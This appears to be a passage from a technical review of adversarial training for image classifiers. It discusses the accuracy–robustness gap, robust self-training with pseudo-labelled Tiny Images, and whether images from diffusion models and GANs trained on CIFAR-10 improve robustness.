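A gap can widen simply because the ordinary model improves faster. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, asked whether extra data can also make the adversarially trained model worse on clean inputs. For the same Gaussian problem they reported three regimes:

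| Attacker | Budget | Clean loss of the robust model as data grows |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Below δ₁μ | Always falls |
| Medium | Between δ₂μ and μ | Falls, rises, then falls again |
| Strong | μ or more | Rises, after a possible short initial fall |

The constants δ₁ and δ₂ lie between 0 and 1, and their values are unspecified. In the medium regime, the rising stage becomes arbitrarily long as ε approaches μ.

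However, the proof uses the same lemma, and here the correction changes the result. With weights of zero, the expected clean loss from one feature is

$$-W\mu\Big[\Phi\Big(\tfrac{\sqrt n(\mu-\varepsilon)}{\sigma}\Big)+\Phi\Big(\tfrac{\sqrt n(\mu+\varepsilon)}{\sigma}\Big)-1\Big]$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is below μ, both Φ terms grow with n, so the loss always falls and the medium regime disappears. The strong regime survives for ε above μ, because the first Φ term then shrinks toward zero.

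A simulation by Min and colleagues, which does not depend on the lemma, gives better evidence for a medium regime. They placed a threshold between two one-dimensional Gaussian classes, with signal and noise both equal to 1, and counted misclassified points. For budgets up to 0.5, the clean error fell after the first three examples. For budgets between about 0.7 and 1, it rose and then fell, and above 1 it kept rising. In a two-dimensional support vector machine, extra data raised the clean loss at a budget of 0.7, even though the signal in each coordinate was 1.

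They also proved a result about misclassified points in a deliberately artificial problem. There are N columns, each with a positive point at height h and a negative point at height −h. The classifier draws a boundary across the columns and keeps it as close to height zero as the training data allow, which would classify every clean point correctly. If ε is above 2h, protecting a positive training point pushes the boundary below the negative point in the same column. Each column in the training set then has one of its two points wrong, while columns without training examples stay correct. On average, n random examples give a clean error of

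$$\tfrac12\Big[1-\Big(1-\tfrac1N\Big)^n\Big]$$

With 100 columns, this is about 5% after 10 examples, 32% after 100, and nearly 50% after 500. Clean accuracy is high at the start only because the default boundary happens to be perfect. The attack is also strong enough to move a point past its counterpart in the other class, so it does not preserve labels.

The kind of data matters as well as the amount. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) considers a model adversarially trained on m normal and n hard examples. In its first-order approximation, adding hard examples raises clean accuracy only while n³ ≤ βm³, for some constant β. Past that fixed ratio of hard to normal examples, adding more hard ones lowers clean accuracy.

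More data can increase the error under attack. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) describes this for estimators that fit noisy training data exactly. In one simulation, the loss under attack rose from 1.23 to 2.25 as the sample size grew from 80 to 300.

### Are real image classes far enough apart?

In most of these constructions, the attacker can move an input to a point where a different label is more likely. If perturbations don't change the correct label, the argument of Raghunathan and colleagues applies instead, and one predictor can be both as accurate as possible and fully robust. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such a predictor is possible for real images.

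They call classes r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. They prove that for such classes, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust to attacks of size r. Before an attack, an input is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from any other. An attack of size r can change each distance by at most r, so the input's own class is still at least as close as any other.

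They then scaled pixel values from 0 to 1 and measured the ℓ∞ distance between each image and the nearest image with a different label. Restricted ImageNet contains images from some of ImageNet's classes.

| Dataset | Budget ε | Smallest distance within training set | Smallest distance from test to training set | Training distance divided by 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
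| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. On all four datasets, the images are far enough apart that an attack within the usual budgets cannot turn one recorded image into another with a different label. Zhang's stripes therefore do not describe these benchmarks. Yang and colleagues also built proof-of-concept networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the datasets, so network capacity did not prevent this on those datasets.

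But the measurements don't refute the example with one reliable feature. An ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference in any single value, and two noisy inputs with thousands of values almost always differ a lot in at least one of them. If 50,000 examples were drawn from that problem with d = 3,072, the closest pair from opposite classes would, by a rough calculation, be about 3.8 apart, or 35 times the attacker's budget of 0.11. The sample would pass the separation test more easily than CIFAR-10 does, even though no classifier with 99% clean accuracy on new data can have more than 19% robust accuracy on this problem.

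Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns every image a class could contain, while their measurements cover only the images in the datasets. They argue that close pairs must be rare, since none appear in the test sets, and that high accuracy and robustness should both be possible on those test sets. That is true, but a classifier that stored the test images with their labels would achieve both too. Their argument therefore doesn't show what a model can do on images it has not seen, which is the question for adversarial training.

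Separation also doesn't make a robust classifier easy to learn. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that, even on separated data, learning a robust linear classifier can take far more examples than learning an ordinary one. Tsipras and colleagues had already argued that even if a perfect classifier exists, part of a network's clean accuracy may come from brittle features, and that the network would lose that part when adversarial training makes those features unusable.

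Yang and colleagues instead attribute the accuracy loss to current training methods. Models trained with adversarial training, TRADES or robust self-training did much better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this difference for TRADES and robust self-training and improved test accuracy. This fits the sample-size view, though the improvement came from a regularizer rather than more images.

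Whether a perturbation preserves the label also depends jointly on the budget and the dimension. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) studies attacks that fool a trained classifier without changing the true label. Such attacks matter only when the budget scales with the dimension at one particular rate. If the budget grows more slowly, perturbations are too weak to have an effect, and if it grows faster, they can flip any true label.

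### Where the two views part

The theorems do not establish whether attacks within 8/255 sometimes mislead people too, or whether the networks in use can represent a classifier that is both accurate and robust. The two views still suggest different experimental results.

Whether extra images need true labels depends on why the model loses accuracy. If it mainly lacks examples of images around which its answer should stay constant, pseudo-labels from an ordinary classifier should work almost as well as human labels. But that classifier makes most of its mistakes on ambiguous images, which are also the images where an attack is most likely to change the right answer. If the lost accuracy is concentrated on those images, true labels should recover some of it that pseudo-labels cannot.

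If adversarial training loses accuracy because it has too few independent examples, images from a generator trained only on the original training set should help little. A large gain in clean accuracy from such images would suggest that part of the problem was the training method's inductive bias, which the images might correct without adding new information about the world.

The most direct disagreement is about whether the gap approaches zero as the amount of data grows. Chen and colleagues' weak regime shows that a gap can widen at first and still end at zero, while the examples of the stripes and the reliable feature show that a gap can stay well above zero however much data is added. Finding out which happens for photographs requires measurements on much larger datasets.

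## Do the extra images need true labels?

In experiments from 2019 and 2020, adversarial training gained nearly as much from extra photographs with pseudo-labels as from the same photographs with true labels. On CIFAR-10, the extra photographs closed about 40% of the clean-accuracy gap, but a gap of several percentage points remained at the usual perturbation budget.

### Finding half a million suitable photographs

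The 80 Million Tiny Images collection came with search keywords, but these are a poor guide to whether an image belongs to one of the CIFAR-10 classes. For *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon and colleagues therefore trained a WRN-28-10 to sort images into eleven classes, the ten from CIFAR-10 and one for everything else. For the eleventh class, they used a million random images with keywords that don't occur in CIFAR-10. The network distinguished CIFAR-10 images from other images with 93.8% accuracy.

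CIFAR-10's test images come from the same collection, so without a check they could have ended up in the training set. Carmon and colleagues deleted every picture within a Euclidean distance of 2000/255 (about 7.8, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1) of any test image. This removed about 13.5 million of the 79.3 million pictures. They then kept the 50,000 pictures that the network assigned most confidently to each CIFAR-10 class.

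Many of the selected "frogs" and "deer" are neither, and Carmon and colleagues estimated that 90% to 95% of the selected pictures were relevant. They left the errors in partly because unlabeled data for other tasks would have them too. They also used CIFAR-10 test images to decide when to stop training the eleven-class network. This small leak of test data affected only which pictures passed the filter.

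### How much of the gap closed

Raghunathan and colleagues used these pictures to compare clean accuracy with and without extra data. The networks are WRN-28-10s, and the budget is 8/255.

| Training | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | None | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary, with pseudo-labels | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
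| RST with PGD | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| RST with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

When both models in each comparison were trained on the same images, the gap fell from 7.9 points to 4.6 for PGD training and from 11.2 to 6.7 for TRADES. Robust accuracy rose in both cases, so the models did not gain clean accuracy by losing robustness.

The original gaps are somewhat uncertain because they depend on which reported accuracies are used. Carmon and colleagues report 84.9% clean accuracy for TRADES, which would make its original gap 10.3 points. Their ordinary network reached 96.0% without extra images, which would widen both original gaps by 0.8 points.

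In the PGD comparison, Raghunathan and colleagues also changed the loss. They gave unaltered images half the weight in the RST loss, while the older PGD model trained only on attacked images. This change may explain some of RST's 4.5-point rise in clean accuracy.

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by training only on attacked images, both with and without the extra images. With the extra images, a WRN-28-10's clean accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.93%, and its robust accuracy under a stronger set of attacks rose from 50.80% to 58.41%. The runs with extra images also trained for longer and used larger batches, but neither change explains the gain. Without the extra images, doubling the training time gave 83.11% clean accuracy, and using the larger batches gave 83.54%.

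They did not train matching ordinary models. Measured against the ordinary models in the table, the gap falls from about 10.4 points to 5.5.

### Smaller budgets

Raghunathan and colleagues showed that RST with the smaller WRN-40-2 had higher clean accuracy at smaller budgets than ordinary training on the labeled images alone, which gave 94.63%.

| Budget ε | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Clean accuracy, RST | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, RST |
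|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 94.15% | 95.58% | 85.59% | 88.74% |
| 2/255 | 92.69% | 95.15% | 77.87% | 83.50% |

This doesn't prove that the gap disappeared, because the ordinary model wasn't trained on the extra images. If they had raised its accuracy by 1.2 points, as they did for the larger network, it would have reached about 95.8%, higher than both RST models. If they had raised it by only 0.4 points, the gain that Carmon and colleagues measured, it would have reached about 95.0%, lower than both.

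The same caution applies to the experiments on small subsets of CIFAR-10. RST had up to 20% lower clean error than ordinary training, but ordinary training used only the few labeled images. A filter trained with all 50,000 labels had also selected the extra images.

RST also helped against rotations and shifts, where robust training doesn't lower clean accuracy. RST raised clean accuracy from 95.0% to 95.8% and robust accuracy from 73.9% to 75.1%.

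### The same images with and without labels

SVHN allows a more direct test of whether true labels matter, because its 531,000 extra images are labeled. Carmon and colleagues trained one model with the true labels and another with pseudo-labels for the same images. They also reported results from ordinary training in each case, which allows a fair calculation of the accuracy gap.

| Training data | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, adversarial | Gap (points) | Robust accuracy, adversarial |
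|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labeled images | 96.6% | 94.7% | 1.9 | 75.3% |
| Plus 531,000 with pseudo-labels | 97.1% | 97.1% | 0.0 | 86.0% |
| Plus 531,000 with true labels | 98.2% | 97.5% | 0.7 | 86.4% |

In adversarial training, extra images with true labels raised clean accuracy by 2.8 points and robust accuracy by 11.1 points. With pseudo-labels, the gains were 2.4 and 10.7 points. True labels therefore mattered little, though proportionally more for clean accuracy.

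The gap in the middle row is zero partly because the ordinary model was weaker, so the result is only a partial success for unlabeled data. Ordinary training gained 1.6 points from the extra images with true labels but only 0.5 with pseudo-labels. When both models had true labels, ordinary training was still 0.7 points ahead.

SVHN is also an easy case. The budget was 4/255 because adversarial training at 8/255 gave weak and inconsistent results. The pseudo-labels were wrong for only 1.6% of the extra images. If true labels matter mainly for ambiguous images, this experiment had few images where they could help.

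Carmon and colleagues found the same pattern with stability training, which uses random noise instead of an attack and gives provable robustness. Clean accuracy was 90.1% without the extra images, 93.2% with pseudo-labels and 93.6% with true labels.

In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato and colleagues kept the labels on 4,000 CIFAR-10 training images and hid them on another 32,000. Adding the unlabeled images raised robust accuracy under a 20-step attack from 32.5% to 54.1%, compared with 55.5% when the model had all the labels. On SVHN, adding 60,000 unlabeled images to 1,000 labeled ones raised it from 66.0% to 84.4%, compared with 86.2% with all the labels.

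The paper says this captures over 95% of the improvement from true labels. That figure matches the ratio of the final accuracies, such as 54.1 to 55.5. Subtracting the starting accuracy first gives 94% of the improvement on CIFAR-10 and 91% on SVHN.

### How good the pseudo-labels have to be

Uesato and colleagues also deliberately made the pseudo-labels worse by training the labeling model on fewer images, which gave error rates from 7% to 48%. Robust accuracy barely changed until about 23% of the labels were wrong. Even at a 48% error rate, robust accuracy was 6.3 points higher than with the best method that used no unlabeled data.

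Ordinary training was much more sensitive to errors in the pseudo-labels, losing about 0.78 points of clean accuracy for every extra point of error. Uesato and colleagues argue that this is because an image with the wrong label can still teach a network to give the same answer for nearby images, but does little to teach it the right answer. If so, poor pseudo-labels could limit a robust model's clean accuracy even when its robust accuracy looks fine.

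Carmon and colleagues found something similar when they removed most of the CIFAR-10 labels but kept the images. With 8,000 labels and the 500,000 extra images, RST matched the robust accuracy of the best model trained with all 50,000 labels and no extra images. With 2,000 labels, its robust accuracy was only two points lower. When labels were this scarce, the robust model's clean accuracy was slightly higher than that of the model that supplied its pseudo-labels.

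A few thousand labels can therefore be enough for good robustness but not for high clean accuracy. The experiment is a little too favorable to RST, because the filter for the extra pictures used every CIFAR-10 label.

### More pictures, or more relevant ones

Carmon and colleagues also trained on random subsets of the 500,000 pictures. With 100,000 pictures, the gain was roughly half the gain from the full set. They saw diminishing returns even on a logarithmic scale, but warned against extrapolating because they had not tuned training for each size. With 40,000 pictures, the model did worse than one with no extra pictures, probably because the training settings were unsuitable.

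Gowal and colleagues went up to a million pictures, using a similar selection process with a different classifier.

| Extra pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 90.95% | 57.29% |
| 500,000 | 90.68% | 59.12% |
| 1,000,000 | 91.00% | 58.89% |

Using five times as many images made almost no difference to clean accuracy. Each larger set added images on which the classifier had lower confidence, so the plateau could come from declining image quality rather than from more data no longer being useful.

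To test relevance separately, Carmon and colleagues replaced part of their 500,000 pictures with random ones from the collection. Adversarial training did about as well with 80% relevant pictures as with the original set, and still gained noticeably when half were irrelevant. When all were irrelevant, the gain was negligible, but the pictures did no harm.

Uesato and colleagues got much worse results with large sets. They kept pictures whose keywords matched a CIFAR-10 class and ranked them by an ordinary classifier's confidence. With a 34-layer network, clean accuracy was 86.04% with 100,000 pictures, 85.85% with 200,000 and only 78.34% with 500,000. Robust accuracy also dropped with the largest set, from 53.35% to 48.99%. Their own adversarial training without extra pictures had reached 87.08% clean accuracy but only 47.10% robust accuracy.

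They blamed irrelevant pictures for the drop. That probably doesn't explain all of it, since Gowal and colleagues used twice as many pictures without any such loss. Too little training may also have contributed. When Gowal and colleagues cut training with 500,000 pictures to a quarter of its usual length, clean accuracy fell from 90.93% to 85.62%. Uesato and colleagues also noticed that their networks had trouble fitting the larger training sets. A 106-layer network trained with 200,000 pictures reached 56.30% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was still only 86.46%.

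### Larger networks

If the networks were simply too small to be both accurate and robust, larger ones should close much of the gap. Gowal and colleagues trained twelve sizes of wide residual network with and without the 500,000 pictures. These three show the range:

| Network | Clean accuracy, no extra pictures | Clean accuracy, extra pictures | Robust accuracy, no extra pictures | Robust accuracy, extra pictures |
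|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 84.85% | 90.93% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| WRN-34-20 | 87.32% | 92.14% | 52.91% | 60.90% |
| WRN-46-20 | 87.22% | 92.08% | 53.24% | 61.14% |

Across all twelve network sizes, the extra images added 4.7 to 6.1 points of clean accuracy and 7.3 to 8.5 points of robust accuracy. Going from the smallest network to the largest added much less, about 2.4 points of clean accuracy without the extra images and 1.2 with them. The best clean accuracy, 92.14%, was more than four points below the 96.4% that a smaller ordinary network reached with the same kind of data.

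Gowal and colleagues then combined their best settings in a WRN-70-16 trained with TRADES. They also averaged the network's weights during training, which makes the result depend less on when training stops. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy, no extra pictures | Clean accuracy, extra pictures | Robust accuracy, no extra pictures | Robust accuracy, extra pictures |
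|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 85.29% | 91.10% | 57.20% | 65.88% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 128/255 | 90.90% | 94.74% | 74.50% | 80.53% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 60.86% | 69.15% | 30.03% | 36.88% |

The largest gain in clean accuracy, 8.3 points, was on CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10. This is consistent with a shortage of images causing much of the accuracy loss. But ordinary training may also gain more from extra images on CIFAR-100, and the paper has no matching ordinarily trained models for comparison.

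### Why stable predictions are not enough

Consistency training uses unlabeled images without pseudo-labels by penalizing the network whenever an attack changes its prediction. For a WRN-28-10 trained this way with the 500,000 extra images, Raghunathan and colleagues list 56.5% robust accuracy and 83.2% clean accuracy. TRADES without the extra images had 55.4% robust accuracy and 84.0% clean accuracy.

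The penalty is low when a network gives the same answer for every perturbation within the budget, whether or not the answer is right. A network that confidently classifies a frog as a deer, before and after every attack, incurs no penalty. The extra images therefore encourage stability without doing much to correct mistakes. In RST, the fixed pseudo-labels also help the network give more accurate answers.

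Carmon and colleagues, who ran the consistency experiment, suggested that a robust network is never accurate enough on clean images to learn well from its own predictions. They also added a second penalty for undecided predictions, which often helps in ordinary semi-supervised learning. On a WRN-40-2, a small weight on this penalty cut clean accuracy from 81.5% to 77.9%, and the largest weight cut it to 19.1%.

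Without that second penalty, consistency training on the smaller network gave slightly higher clean accuracy than training without extra pictures, 81.5% against 81.3%, so the loss on the larger network doesn't always occur. Pseudo-labels do seem better on CIFAR-10, where Uesato and colleagues also found them more effective than consistency training when unlabeled images were plentiful. On SVHN, the two methods performed about equally well.

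Carmon and colleagues also tested whether heavily altered copies of the labeled images could replace new photographs. In earlier work, AutoAugment, which applies a learned set of image changes, had raised clean accuracy to 97.4% with ordinary training. With adversarial training, clean accuracy fell from 84.8% to 84.5%, so AutoAugment widened the accuracy gap.

### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

Researchers repeating these experiments can no longer get the images from their original source because the Tiny Images collection was withdrawn. Prabhu and Birhane examined its offensive categories in *Large image datasets* (2020). According to *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020), their investigation found racist and misogynistic slurs among the labels and led to the withdrawal. VentureBeat reported that nearly 2,000 images were labeled with the same racial slur and that the collection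 also included sexual photographs taken without consent.

The creators, from MIT and New York University, built the collection automatically by searching the web for nouns from WordNet, a database of English words. In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), they said people could not reliably check 80 million pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels. They took the collection offline permanently in mid-2020 and, as Biometric Update reported, asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies.

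Practice did not change at once, and Gowal and colleagues' October 2020 paper still used the 500,000 pictures, along with new selections of up to a million. Many later studies have used generated images instead. Researchers have continued to study unlabeled data, for example in the 2025 work on latent clustering.

Real images from another collection might not improve accuracy on CIFAR-10 as much as those from Tiny Images, because CIFAR-10's test images came from Tiny Images. Even Tiny Images helped less than CIFAR-10's own images. When Uesato and colleagues added 32,000 unlabeled images to 4,000 labeled ones, robust accuracy reached 54.1% with images from CIFAR-10 but only 48.6% with filtered images from Tiny Images.

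## Can images generated from the training set count as new data?

The generated images that replaced Tiny Images in many studies usually come from a model trained on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs as the classifier. Everything in them must come from those photographs, from random numbers or from assumptions built into the generator, so it isn't obvious why they should help. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) examines a similar question for ordinary classifiers and text-to-image models, and finds that relevant real images from the generator's own training data work better than generated ones. When the generator is trained only on CIFAR-10, the classifier already has all of those real images.

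Adversarial training still benefits from images generated from the training set. In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021), Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on a million generated images and no photographs. Its robust accuracy on real test images was 53.1%, compared with 48.7% after training on the 50,000 photographs.

### The procedure

A year after the Tiny Images experiments of Gowal's team, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, adapted robust self-training to generated images. They trained a generative model and an ordinary classifier on the original training set, sampled images from the generator, and let the classifier pseudo-label them. A new classifier then trained adversarially on the original and generated images together, minimizing

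$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\Big[\max_{\delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat D}\Big[\max_{\delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,c(x))\Big]$$

Here D is the original training set, D̂ is the generator's distribution, and c(x) is the pseudo-label. The mixing factor α is the share of each training batch that comes from the original photographs. An α of 1 gives standard adversarial training, and an α of 0 leaves only generated images. In practice, Gowal and colleagues used the TRADES loss and sampled a million images in advance.

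This question arises only if the generator was trained without outside data. The generator used for TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, was trained on all of ImageNet, so those results don't show how much images generated from the training set alone can help.

### Blurry samples that still help

Gowal and colleagues suspected that extra images help only if they are diverse and complement the training set, meaning that they come from the same distribution as the training set without duplicating its images. Ordinary image augmentations produce variants close to the original photographs, which might explain why most had failed to improve robust accuracy.

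They tested the idea with a very crude generator. For each CIFAR-10 class, they fitted a multivariate Gaussian to the 5,000 training images and sampled 100,000 new ones. The samples are extremely blurry, but adding them to the training of a WRN-28-10 raised robust accuracy whenever photographs made up 50% to 90% of each batch. The best result, with 80% photographs, was 55.37%, compared with 54.44% without the samples. At that setting, each sample had an eightieth of a photograph's weight in training.

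The 0.93-point gain from adding generated images is small but probably real, because ten networks trained without them varied by only 0.39 points around their average, and several ratios of photographs to generated images gave an improvement. Robust accuracy fell when photographs made up less than half of the mix.

### Conditions for matching training on real data

Gowal and colleagues also worked out when training on generated images would make a classifier as robust as training on the true distribution. They assumed that realistic images within the perturbation budget of each other always have the same label. The ordinary classifier must also label every realistic image correctly. The other requirements depend on the network's capacity.

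A network with limited capacity can't fit every image, so training favors the kinds that occur most often. If the generator produces some kinds of images too often and others too rarely, the network fits the first at the expense of the second. The generator's distribution must therefore match that of real images.

A network with unlimited capacity doesn't have to compromise, so two weaker requirements replace the match:

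- **Few adversarial samples.** The generator must not produce images that lie within the budget of a realistic image but get a different pseudo-label. Such samples would demand contradictory answers in the same place.
- **Coverage.** Every region of realistic images must have some chance of appearing among the samples, however small.

Without contradictions, the network can reduce its loss to zero. If the loss is zero on samples that cover all realistic images, the network is correct and robust on all of them, whatever else the generator produces. The requirement about adversarial samples is easier to meet than it may seem, because random sampling rarely finds adversarial examples, even though ordinary classifiers have them near almost every image. Even strong attacks need thousands of attempts when they lack access to gradients.

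A Gaussian gives every region some probability, so it satisfies the coverage requirement, but a million blurry samples from it would almost certainly include nothing like a photograph. The theorem assumes unlimited computation, so it doesn't really explain an improvement from a million samples. It also assumes perfect pseudo-labels on unaltered images, so it explains little about how adversarial training could recover clean accuracy.

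The conditions don't have to hold exactly in practice. Images from a better generator raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 to 58.15%, even though the classifier that pseudo-labeled them was only 74.47% accurate.

To test the effect of coverage, Gowal and colleagues treated the output of BigGAN, another image generator, as the real distribution. They drew 99% of the training samples from the Gaussian fit and 1% from BigGAN, and varied how many of the ten classes that 1% included. Every network improved as more classes were included, and larger networks improved more. With all ten classes, a WRN-70-16 was 17.37 points ahead of a ResNet-18. This supports the claim that capacity can make up for a poor generator if the samples cover the real distribution.

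### Four generators compared

Gowal and colleagues then compared four generators trained only on CIFAR-10. BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. VDVAE is a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images and reconstruct them. DDPM is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps.

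They took 10,000 images from each source and found each one's nearest neighbor among 10,000 training images, 10,000 test images and the other samples, measuring distance in the features of an image-recognition network. Samples from an ideal generator would have a third of their nearest neighbors in each set. Coverage is the share of test images that are the closest test image to at least one sample. The table includes mixup, which blends pairs of training images, for comparison.

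| Source | Neighbor in training set | Neighbor in test set | Neighbor among own samples | Coverage of test set | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 90.3% | 3.9% | 5.8% | 45.6% | not given |
| Gaussian fit | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 12.2% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 12.0% | 12.1% | 75.9% | 33.8% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 15.0% | 14.8% | 70.2% | 39.1% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.1% | 27.2% | 44.7% | 48.3% | 58.17% |
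| DDPM | 29.3% | 29.2% | 41.5% | 49.1% | 60.73% |

Robust accuracy rises with coverage across the five generators, including the Gaussian. DDPM samples are also as likely to be close to a test image as to a training image. If DDPM mostly copied its training set, its samples would be much closer to the training images. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that the distance measure is rough, but the result suggests that DDPM samples cover some of the space between the training images.

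### How close the generated images are to real ones

Sehwag and colleagues explain the benefit through the distance between the real and generated distributions. They define a classifier's average robustness, Rob, as the average distance from an image to the nearest point that the classifier gets wrong. For a classifier h, the real distribution D and the generated distribution D̃, they proved that

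$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)\big|\le W(D,\tilde D)$$

where W is the conditional Wasserstein distance. It pairs real and generated images of the same class in the way that makes the average distance between partners as small as possible.

The proof uses the triangle inequality. A real image's distance to its nearest misclassified point is at most its distance to its generated partner plus the partner's distance to its own nearest misclassified point. Averaging over all pairs gives the bound in one direction, and swapping the two distributions gives the other.

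Unlimited generated images can shrink the robust generalization gap, but they add an error of at most W. A generator that only reproduced its 50,000 training photographs would not help, and the bound doesn't explain how a generator gets closer to the real distribution than its training set is.

Estimating W from samples is hard, so Sehwag and colleagues trained networks to tell generated images from real ones while an attacker altered both. Without an attack, a ResNet-18 identified images from each of the seven generators with at least 98% accuracy. Under attack, its accuracy on DDPM images dropped to near chance at very small budgets, while most GAN images remained recognizable at larger ones. They defined ARC as the area between chance and the curve of accuracy against budget. Ranking the generators by ARC gave the same order as ranking them by the robust accuracy of classifiers trained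 on their images.

However, their theorem shows only that W is at least four times ARC, so a low ARC doesn't guarantee a small W. The main evidence for ARC is the matching ranking.

The labels may also have influenced that ranking. Three of the generators, including DDPM, produced unlabeled images, which Sehwag and colleagues labeled with a classifier that had 99.0% clean accuracy. The other four generated images for a requested class. In ordinary training on generated images alone, each of the three classifier-labeled sets gave higher clean accuracy than any of the other four. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the accurate classifier rather than the images.

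### Does ordinary training gain as much?

Generated images seem to help ordinary training much less than adversarial training, which suggests that they don't simply act as new photographs. When Sehwag and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on a million DDPM images without attacks, its clean accuracy was 94.8%. They don't give a matching figure for photographs, but the larger WRN-28-10 reaches 95.2% with them. In adversarial training, the same DDPM images gave robust accuracy 4.4 points higher than the photographs did.

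*Adversarial Training with Synthesized Data* (Bayat and Rish, 2024) also reports that adversarial training benefits significantly from generated images while ordinary training does not. But ordinary training can sometimes benefit too. According to the literature review in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026), images from diffusion models trained from scratch can raise the accuracy of ordinary classifiers on CIFAR-10, though by less than the same number of real images. GAN images lower it on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Replacing many real images with generated ones, without enlarging the training set, also lowers accuracy.

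If generated images help a robust model more than an ordinary one, they can narrow the clean-accuracy gap even when both models train on them.

### Why robust training needs to know more about the images

Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?*, offer an explanation based on linear and logistic regression. Suppose the correct output is a linear function of Gaussian inputs with parameters θ₀, plus noise. The most accurate model is θ₀ itself, however the inputs are distributed. The most robust model also depends on their covariance Σ:

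$$\theta_\varepsilon=(I+\lambda\,\Sigma^{-1})^{-1}\theta_0$$

The positive number λ depends on the attack. If the inputs are independent, the formula multiplies the weight of an input with variance s by s/(s + λ). With λ = 1, an input with variance 4 keeps 80% of its weight, while one with variance ¼ keeps 20%. Robust training therefore requires estimating how much each input varies, which can be done without labels.

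As in the linear regression of Raghunathan and colleagues, ordinary training on pseudo-labels only recovers the estimate that produced the labels. Adversarial training also inherits that estimate's errors, but the extra inputs help it estimate the input covariance Σ more accurately. Label errors also matter less under attack, because the adversarial loss is less sensitive to the model that supplied the labels than to the model being trained.

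Xing and colleagues split the remaining error into two parts, one caused by wrong pseudo-labels and the other by the difference between the generated and real distributions. With a perfect generator and unlimited samples, the second part disappears, leaving a smaller error than that of standard adversarial training. This advantage grows with the attack budget.

Xing and colleagues argue that a generator trained on the same data can still estimate Σ more accurately if it has useful assumptions built in. Suppose most inputs are related mainly to their neighbors, as nearby pixels are. The covariance of a CIFAR-10 image has about 4.7 million separate entries, far too many to estimate accurately from 5,000 images per class. A generator that assumes distant inputs are nearly unrelated has much less to estimate. Xing and colleagues proved that, if the assumption is true and there are enough dimensions,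 the error from the generator becomes negligible compared with the error from the labels. Standard adversarial training has no simple way to use the same assumption.

Their theory also fits the blurry Gaussian samples. Adding a few samples from a poor generator reduces the estimate's random error but introduces a systematic error that grows with the square of their share of the data. A small share can therefore help even when a large one would hurt.

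The analysis covers simple models and robust error. Most of it assumes that the generator is independent of the training data, but the example with neighboring inputs does not. Xing later analyzed the same two-stage method for two-layer networks in *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression* (2025).

### Relief from overfitting, or just more computation

Generated images might also help by making the training set harder to memorize. This would reduce overfitting, the decline in robust test accuracy late in training that early stopping avoids. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, call large sets of diffusion images arguably the most effective remedy so far. Bayat and Rish also propose using generated data to avoid this overfitting.

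This could explain why ordinary training gains less, since it overfits less. *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation* (2023) gives some support. In ordinary CIFAR-10 training without standard augmentation, networks overfit, and even low-quality GAN images improved their test accuracy.

But reduced overfitting can't be the whole explanation. Gowal and colleagues chose the best checkpoint on a validation set for every network, which already avoids most of the late decline. Generator quality also made a large difference. A million blurry samples are as hard to memorize as a million DDPM images, but they added only 0.93 points of robust accuracy, compared with 6.29 for DDPM.

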